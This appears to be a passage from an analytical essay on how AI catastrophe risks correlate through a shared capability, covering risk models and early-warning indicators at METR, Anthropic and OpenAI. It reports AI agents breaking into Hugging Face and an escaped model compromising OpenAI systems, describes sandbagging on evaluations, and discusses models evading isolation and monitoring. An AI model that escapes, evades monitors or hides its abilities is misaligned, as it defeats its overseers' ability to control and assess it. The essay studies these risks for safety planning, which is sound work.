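The effect also depends on how many hazards the skill links. The evidence for a direct link is strongest for cyberattack and loss of control. If the skill linked only two of the four hazards and the other two stayed independent at 5% each, the chance of two or more catastrophes would be 1.8%, much closer to the figure for independent hazards.

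A shared cause also changes which precautions help most. Eliminating one of the four linked hazards would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 16.1% to 12.9%, while halving the chance that the skill arrives would lower it to 10.0%. But developers want general skills for commercial reasons, so delaying such a skill could cost far more than protecting a single field.

### When a shared cause increases expected harm

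If every catastrophe does one unit of damage, the expected damage is 0.2 units a year whether or not the hazards share a cause. Expected damage rises only if catastrophes that happen together do more damage than they would separately. They could do so by overwhelming the same hospitals, security teams or emergency services.

If each catastrophe does twice as much damage in a year with two or more, expected damage is about 0.23 units when the hazards are independent and 0.27 when they share the skill, or roughly 20% more. Counting by year probably overstates the overlap, because responders may recover from a catastrophe in January before another happens in November.

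In the most extreme case, two events together cause an extinction that neither would cause alone. Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, notes that extinctions of other animals often have several causes. For humans, for example, a nuclear war could reduce the population and a pandemic could then reduce it further.

But joint harm can also be smaller than the sum of the separate harms. If one catastrophe would kill everyone, a second could do no further damage, so only the chance of at least one would matter. A shared cause would lower that chance from 18.5% to 16.1%.

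### What one catastrophe reveals about the others

If one hazard causes a catastrophe, the chance that the shared skill has arrived rises from 25% to 85% (0.25 × 17% ÷ 5%). The chance that each other hazard also causes a catastrophe that year is then 0.85 × 17% + 0.15 × 1%, or 14.6%, nearly three times the original 5%.

The correlation between any two of the hazards is about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always happen together. When events are rare, even a correlation this small can greatly raise the probability of another once one has happened.

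This reasoning works only while people are unsure whether the skill has arrived. If they know it has, the first catastrophe leaves the chance of each remaining hazard unchanged at 17%. The calculation also assumes that nobody responds to the first catastrophe. If a government withdrew the most capable models after a severe cyberattack, the other hazards might become less likely.

### Limits on the total when dependence is unknown

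Even if we know nothing about how hazards are related, their separate probabilities limit the total:

largest single probability ≤ chance of at least one ≤ sum of the probabilities

The upper limit is the sum of the separate chances, capped at 100%. In the example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 5%, if all four always happen in the same years, and 20%, if no two ever happen in the same year.

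The chance of all four can be anywhere from 0% to 5%. The 0.0006% in the table therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption of independence. Adding the probabilities gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it barely limits the chance of several at once.

Toby Ord recommends a similar check in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which could permanently destroy humanity's potential. According to readers' notes titled *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord suggests assuming that risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, to see how the conclusions change. For the four hazards, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 18.5%, 5% and 20% respectively. Ord expects most pairs of risks to have some positive correlation, though the readers ask whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably.

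Ord also discusses risk factors, conditions that make existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one directly. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guesses that about a tenth of it would disappear if we knew the great powers would not go to war with each other. Great-power war therefore contributes more than one percentage point, more than most of the specific risks he examines. By the same method, the shared skill in the example contributes about 12 percentage points, because without it the chance of any catastrophe would fall from 16.1% to 3.9%.

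*A critique of The Precipice*, by four readers, praises the mathematics Ord uses to combine risks but doubts that the estimates that go into it are reliable. The critics would put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand disasters and recover from them. Building it doesn't require knowing how risks are correlated, and resilience would be especially useful if several catastrophes happened in the same year.

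### Common-cause failures in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long had to deal with shared causes, because a power plant relies on backup equipment. Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But a single maintenance mistake could disable both.

The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. If *Q* is the chance that a single component fails, the chance that all *n* components fail is approximately

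β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)^*n*

With β = 0.1, the two pumps fail together about one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if they failed independently. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software company's guide, describes this as the most basic model of common-cause failure. The guide leaves out coincidental independent failures, so its formula is just β*Q*.

Analysts have to decide which components belong in the same group. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says the components in a group usually have similar makers, maintenance or surroundings. It also warns that uncertainty about common-cause failures can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates. Common-cause failures are rare, so a single operator sees few of them. *Dependent and Common Cause Failures* (Signoret and Leroy, 2020) stresses the need for operators in several countries to share their data.

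The model fits AI hazards imperfectly because a shared skill makes catastrophes more likely but doesn't automatically cause all of them. With β = 0.1, the chance that two given hazards both happen is 0.70%, close to the 0.73% in the shared-skill example. But the chance that all four happen is 0.5%, about 24 times as high as in that example. Two models can therefore give similar probabilities for every pair of hazards but very different probabilities for all of them happening.

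The beta-factor model is more useful for AI safeguards because several safeguards usually have to fail before harm occurs, as with backup pumps. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures instead come from a shared cause that disables all three (β = 0.2), they fail together about 2% of the time. A general skill could be such a shared cause if it helped an agent get past several safeguards.

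### The credit model and the crisis of 2008

Lenders face a similar problem when they estimate how many borrowers might default at once. In the one-factor credit model, each borrower *i* has a score

*X*ᵢ = √ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*ᵢ

Here *M* is the state of the economy and *Z*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a cut-off, which the lender sets to match the individual default rate. The correlation ρ determines how much the economy matters. When ρ is 0, borrowers default independently, and when it is 1, they all have the same score.

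In a simple example, each loan in a large pool has a 5% chance of default in a year, and an investor loses money only if more than 20% of them default. The investor loses money about once in 9,000 years if ρ is 0.05, but about once in 43 years if ρ is 0.2. The average default rate is 5% in both cases, so an analyst could estimate it correctly and still misjudge the investor's risk by a factor of about 200.

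Before 2008, banks and rating agencies used models of this kind to value securities backed by pools of US mortgages. Much of their data came from years when house prices were rising and struggling borrowers could often sell or refinance. When prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted together, and even securities with top ratings lost money. Besides misjudging the correlation between defaults, the models underestimated how likely individual borrowers were to default, because lending had become lax.

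*Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) notes that institutions can often estimate individual losses reasonably well but still find it much harder to estimate how those losses depend on one another. Standard methods often assume the same bell-curve dependence as the credit model, which can make extreme losses that happen together look rarer than they are, even when the correlation is right.

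### How AI risk models treat dependence

AI risk modelling has less data than banking or nuclear safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the field nascent and lists interdependence between risks among its unsolved problems. Researchers often examine one risk at a time. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps a separate route to harm for each of six risks.

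Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that simply adding up the failure probabilities of separate components is invalid for complex systems. They describe two better tools. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show how some events change the probability of others. A copula links probability distributions mathematically without specifying what causes the link. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses a copula with the same bell-curve dependence as the credit model.

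The four-hazard example is a Bayesian network with arrows from the skill to each hazard. It needs only three numbers: the 25% chance of the skill, the 17% chance of each hazard if the skill exists, and the 1% chance if it doesn't. Fully describing how four hazards could combine would take 15 numbers. The network needs fewer because it assumes that the skill is the only connection between the hazards and affects them all equally.

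*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from SaferAI, a research group, also uses Bayesian networks. It represents a known common cause, such as an attacker's skill, as an event with arrows to everything it affects. It estimates the probability of each step of an attack given that the earlier steps succeeded. However, it treats alternative routes to the same goal as independent unless they share a step. It also does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

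If the same cause raises both the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success, treating the two as independent can make the estimate of expected harm too low. Suppose there are equally likely to be 100 or 300 attempts, and the chance that each one succeeds is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. If the two are independent, we expect four successful attacks. If 100 attempts always come with a 1% chance and 300 with a 3% chance, we expect five, the average of one and nine.

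Dependence between the steps of a single attack also matters. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of completing each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. Each step has a 50% chance overall, so treating the steps as independent gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true chance is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%. When events are positively correlated, assuming independence is cautious for the chance that at least one of several hazards causes a catastrophe, because it overestimates that chance, but it underestimates the chance of a catastrophe that requires several steps.

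SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack at three levels of AI capability. In almost every case, the estimates became more uncertain as capability rose. Anyone adding up the nine risks would also need to account for uncertainty about which capability level is realistic, because misjudging it would affect all nine estimates.

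In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues found that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. The argument against independence is stronger within one field than between fields, since Mythos Preview improved far more in cyberattack than in biology.

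Measuring every dependence would be difficult. A risk model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating these correlations could add so much uncertainty that there would be no point in including them. They suggest keeping the number of parameters small and comparing several risk models built on different assumptions.

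They also point out that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because the models cover a small selection of scenarios. Better estimates of correlation would not fix this, since the total would still leave out any scenario missing from the model.

### A shared skill or a shared model?

Hazards can also rise together because many people rely on the same AI model. One flaw could then affect all of those people at once, even if the model gained no new skill. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes how a single failure in an AI service could cause losses across all of a company's contracts. It finds too little historical data on AI catastrophes to measure this dependence directly, and suggests using data on cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents instead.

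Insurers that use the same model can still have different outcomes, though. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that they may adapt it differently or be exposed to different losses. The paper proposes comparing the errors of a shared model with those of separately trained alternatives, keeping everything else the same. The difference would show how much of the correlation comes from sharing the model.

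Flaws and skills that models share also need different remedies. Using models from several developers would limit the damage from a flaw in one of them, and the developer could withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers. Neither step removes a skill that all leading models have gained. A criminal needs only one model that has the skill and weak safeguards, so a wider choice of models could make misuse easier.

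A shared skill is also likely to last longer than shared causes in other fields. Economies recover from recessions, and engineers can correct a maintenance mistake. But once an open-weight model has a dangerous skill, anyone with a copy can keep using it, so the higher probability would persist unless defences improved.

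## Do general skills give early warning of several hazards?

If several hazards depend on one skill, tracking that skill could give early warning of all of them. AI companies have tried this since 2023, mainly by testing how long a model can work alone. Models reached one early-warning threshold of this kind more than a year before any reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack, but only weeks before Anthropic tightened its safeguards for biology. Such tests are also better at identifying models too weak to be dangerous than at identifying which strong models are dangerous.

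### What makes a good leading indicator

A leading indicator is something measurable that changes before the harm it is meant to warn of. To be useful, it must rarely miss a danger and must change early enough for people to act. How much time they need depends on the response, since delaying a release is much quicker than replacing a hospital's old equipment.

Catching more dangers usually means raising more false alarms. A company that adds safeguards as soon as a model can finish one-hour tasks will rarely act too late, but it will also restrict many models that could not have done serious harm.

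An indicator should also predict a hazard better than the date alone does. Nearly all AI scores rise over time, so a general skill is informative only if models that are ahead of the trend in that skill are also ahead in the hazardous ability. Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in general skills and in cyberattack, but not in biology.

### METR's 2024 protocol

In 2024 METR (formerly ARC Evals) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. The protocol covers models acting on their own and stolen models that the thief is using. A model still counts as autonomous if it hires or manipulates people to help it.

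The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, with tasks at each level about four times as long as those at the level before. The last column shows an agent's results from one of METR's invented examples.

| Level | Time a person needs | Typical task | Example agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Quick question or piece of code | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problem | 94% |
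| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repairing a server | 80% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Working out a hidden function from its outputs | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicating a machine-learning paper | 10% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Finding duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Large attack on a computer network | 0% |

To score an agent, evaluators average its success rates within each level and add up the seven averages. If the total is *S*, the agent's time horizon in hours is

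*H* = 4^*S* / 60

The agent in the table totals 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. An agent that completed every task in the first three levels and no longer tasks would total 3, for a horizon of 64 minutes. METR has since replaced this sum with a fitted curve.

A single score can hide an odd mix of abilities. Another of METR's examples fails 30% of the tasks at level 1 but completes 20% of those at level 6, and its horizon is 2.8 hours. METR advises evaluators to treat such a score as misleading.

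METR did not feel able to defend a full set of danger levels, but it offered one very conservative bound, which applied only to risks from autonomous systems. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that storing, using or releasing the model would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The bound also covered training a successor with up to four times the effective computing power.

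The bound soon stopped being useful. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes on METR's later scale. Anthropic added its first strong biology safeguards a month later. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cyber capability about ten months after o3, and designated its first Critical one about 16 months after o3. That is a reasonable lead for cyberattack, although it is weak evidence by the calendar test.

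METR never meant the protocol to cover models that help people by giving advice, so the short lead in biology is not really a failure of the protocol. METR also acknowledged that the protocol would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers, or one that knew nothing about software but excelled at everything else. METR tested general autonomy first because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be "quite general", at least across language-based computer tasks. The Hugging Face break-in fits that expectation, since it took many different computer skills. But it is weak evidence about persuasion or biology, where the first dangerous model could still be a narrower one.

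### From trigger to checkpoint at Anthropic

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) made an early form of autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. It planned to test models on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours and resembled simple parts of surviving and gathering resources online. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and would meet the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

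This warning threshold was sensitive. A model with only a 7% chance of success on each try would have about a 52% chance of meeting it by succeeding at least once in ten tries. Anthropic chose the rule because it expected developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

METR preferred average success rates to counting a single success, which it argued makes results erratic and lets companies rerun a test until they get the result they want. A model that succeeds at routine tasks 10% of the time is also very unlikely to complete a plan that requires dozens of them in sequence. But METR accepted that this reasoning fails for tasks such as building a weapon, where one success among many parallel attempts may be enough. The same general score can therefore indicate little danger in one hazard domain and serious danger in another.

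In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic saw these tasks as a possible step towards both autonomous replication and automated AI research. If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic would consider that enough to show the model had not reached its new threshold for AI research.

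Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it now believed replication ability at that level would not require the stronger safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had downgraded the threshold without explaining why. Anthropic did give a reason in the policy's list of changes, but no evidence there that outsiders could check.

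By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks about five hours long, well within the checkpoint's range. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. It began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models instead of relying only on those judgments. The company had been able to use the checkpoint to reassure people about weak models, but couldn't use it to determine how dangerous stronger ones were.

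The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has two thresholds for autonomy. The first concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals alone and conceal what they are doing. A model would meet the second, which concerns automated research, by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or by helping to double the pace of AI progress.

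These definitions are closer to actual danger than a list of software tasks is, but they are harder to measure, and a model may meet them later. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or easier thresholds with lighter requirements may make sense.

Anthropic's response to an alarm has also become less automatic. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says it can't commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, because less careful developers might move ahead.

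### OpenAI's "Long-range Autonomy"

In April 2025, OpenAI split "Model Autonomy", a category it had been tracking, into three. AI self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", which has formal thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not formally track, because it judged that its accounts of how those two abilities could cause severe harm were not yet mature enough.

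OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, without human direction, sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This includes deceiving people when the plan requires it. Unlike METR's horizon, the definition combines general persistence with a particular harm, so a model that could work for a week on accounting software would not necessarily qualify.

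OpenAI also warned that a model with both High cyber skill and Long-range Autonomy might get past the isolation and monitoring that restrict it, and so compromise the company's ability to track and reduce "all other risks". This is the clearest statement in either company's rules that one ability could affect every hazard at once.

Something close to this happened 15 months later, in July 2026, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had identified the danger in advance but had not linked that warning to a measurement that would trigger monitoring.

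OpenAI now chooses which models to monitor by their overall capability, not their score in one hazard domain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

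In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was already under way. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Instead, it announced the revision 11 days after reporting that Astra might already have reached it.

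### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts could provide warning before a dangerous model exists. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used models' release dates to predict their general ability, then used that to predict their scores on tests of software, cybersecurity and AI research. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by the start of 2026. The best score by then was about 81%, so the forecast was slightly too high, although they had worried it might be too low.

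Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete have been less steady. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth Cotra had expected for the whole year. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

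METR's November results of about a working week fall between the two forecasts. If a working week is 40 hours, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, or less than three months of growth at the recent pace. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime. A three-month error would hardly matter for planning the next decade, but it could use up most of the time a company needs to prepare safeguards.

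Cotra also doubts that time horizons will keep their meaning for very long tasks. People can seldom split a one-hour debugging job between several workers, but they can usually split a project lasting months. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of almost any size. Going from 40 to 80 hours could then matter much more than going from 4 to 8, even though both are a single doubling. Cotra expects this teamwork to succeed only partly, because splitting up a project is itself a long task.

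### When the tests stop working

Tests tend to become less precise just as models become dangerous. METR's 2024 task set had only one or two tasks in each of its top two levels. Its later set had 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them by March 2026.

Tests for particular hazards also become less informative over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI built a second version of the test from newer flaws in case the model had seen the answers in training. A perfect score also can't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures.

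Evaluators can underestimate a model if they don't draw out its best performance. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A model that notices it is being tested could hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or do badly because it is suspicious, as Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have done in the simulated vending business. This is especially a problem for a general measure, because one hidden ability could make several hazards look less serious. OpenAI's remedy is to find ways to get the model's full performance or, if that fails, to assume a cautious upper limit for it.

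Treating a model as having crossed a threshold because OpenAI can't rule it out increases false alarms. If tests become less informative, OpenAI will have to do this with more models, and people will learn less about the danger when a model is said to have crossed one.

### How much time is left to act?

When a general skill grows exponentially, the warning time depends on the skill level chosen to trigger the warning. The table assumes that a hazard becomes serious once models can complete tasks of a certain length. The last column uses the faster growth rate and adds the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber.

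| Alarm set at | Warning if length doubles every 7 months | Warning if it doubles every 3.6 months | Warning before open-weight models get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the dangerous length | 7 months | 3.6 months | 8–11 months |
| A quarter | 14 months | 7.2 months | 11–14 months |
| An eighth | 21 months | 10.8 months | 15–18 months |

Faster growth has roughly halved the warning from any fixed alarm, and measurement error could remove much of the rest. Errors in the human times could plausibly make a horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the warning by about 4.3 months, which is more than the total warning from an alarm set at half the dangerous length.

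Infrequent testing also reduces warning time. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for full assessments after six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if effective computing power had grown fourfold. At the recent pace, horizons more than triple in six months, so a model could go from below the halfway alarm to above the danger level between two assessments.

The lag before open-weight models catch up matters most for misuse, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. If the lag is four to seven months, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between August and November 2026. They would match Astra between January and April 2027, counting from 1 September, when OpenAI designated it Critical. These dates are rough, since the lag is a pattern across many models and may not hold for one that was unusually far ahead.

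OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may benefit from advanced AI before attackers have equally good tools. A few months may be enough to fix widely used software, but not to modernise a water company. The five-month lag for open-weight models also applies only to cyberattack, and their lag in biology might be longer or shorter.

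For loss of control, the lag provides no time. A dangerous model could act inside its developer's systems before anyone outside has heard of it, as happened in July. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a few days of testing had shown major advances in Astra and that the company could no longer rule out Critical ability. It confirmed the finding 25 days later. The warning was useful because OpenAI could still delay parts of Astra's training and release, but it concerned a model that already existed.

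### General or domain-specific indicators?

Cyberattack has good general and hazard-specific indicators. Time horizons show that models are getting better at long computer tasks, while tests such as ExploitBench measure whether they can turn flaws into attacks. The cyber tests are more precise than trends in general ability, but companies usually get the test results only once a model is nearly ready. The general trends can guide investment in defences a year ahead.

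General autonomy is a poor indicator of biological risk as long as a person does the laboratory work. Trials that measure what novices or trained scientists can do with a model's help assess the risk more directly, but they take months, and their results may be out of date by the time they finish. For example, the 153-person trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Autonomy would become a better indicator if agents began to run automated laboratories with little human help.

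OpenAI has neither kind of formal alarm for fraud. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and into the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. Banks can count the money their customers lose, but losses rise only after the harm has begun.

A general measure covers only part of the danger of loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides this risk into three tiers that combine autonomy with the ability to escape detection. In the middle tier, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Requiring both abilities should reduce false alarms about models that do such work well but can't evade monitoring. However, a model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that it has reached the tier.

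Companies could sensibly use general measures to decide when to test and domain-specific measures to decide which safeguards to add. A jump in time horizon would then lead to new tests in every hazard domain, including those where the last results were reassuring. Companies would still need some tests on a fixed schedule, because a model that is dangerous in only one domain might never show such a jump.

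Early warning matters most for AI research, since faster research would shorten the time available in every other field. OpenAI defines two signs that a model has reached its Critical level for self-improvement. The leading sign is an agent better than any human research scientist, which is hard to measure. It is easier to measure the lagging sign, which is a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, sustained for several months. But if OpenAI waited three months to confirm it, AI would already have advanced by about three generations.
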